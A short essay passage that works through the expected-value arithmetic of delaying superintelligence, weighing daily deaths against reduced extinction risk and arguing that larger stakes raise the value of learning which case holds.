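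If a superintelligence would prevent all of today's 170,000 deaths a day, delaying it by a year means 62 million more deaths. If the delay lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it saves 80 million expected lives, a net gain of 18 million. If it lowers the risk by only half a point, it saves 40 million, a net loss of 22 million. As in Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste, making the stakes ten times as large on both sides doesn't change whether the delay is worthwhile in either case, so you can't decide whether to speed up or slow down from their size.

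Larger stakes do make it more valuable to find out which answer is right. If the two cases are equally likely, delaying loses two million lives on average, so someone who has to guess should not delay. Someone who first learned how much the delay would reduce the risk could delay only when it helped, and would save nine million lives on average. With stakes ten times as large, the same knowledge would save 90 million.
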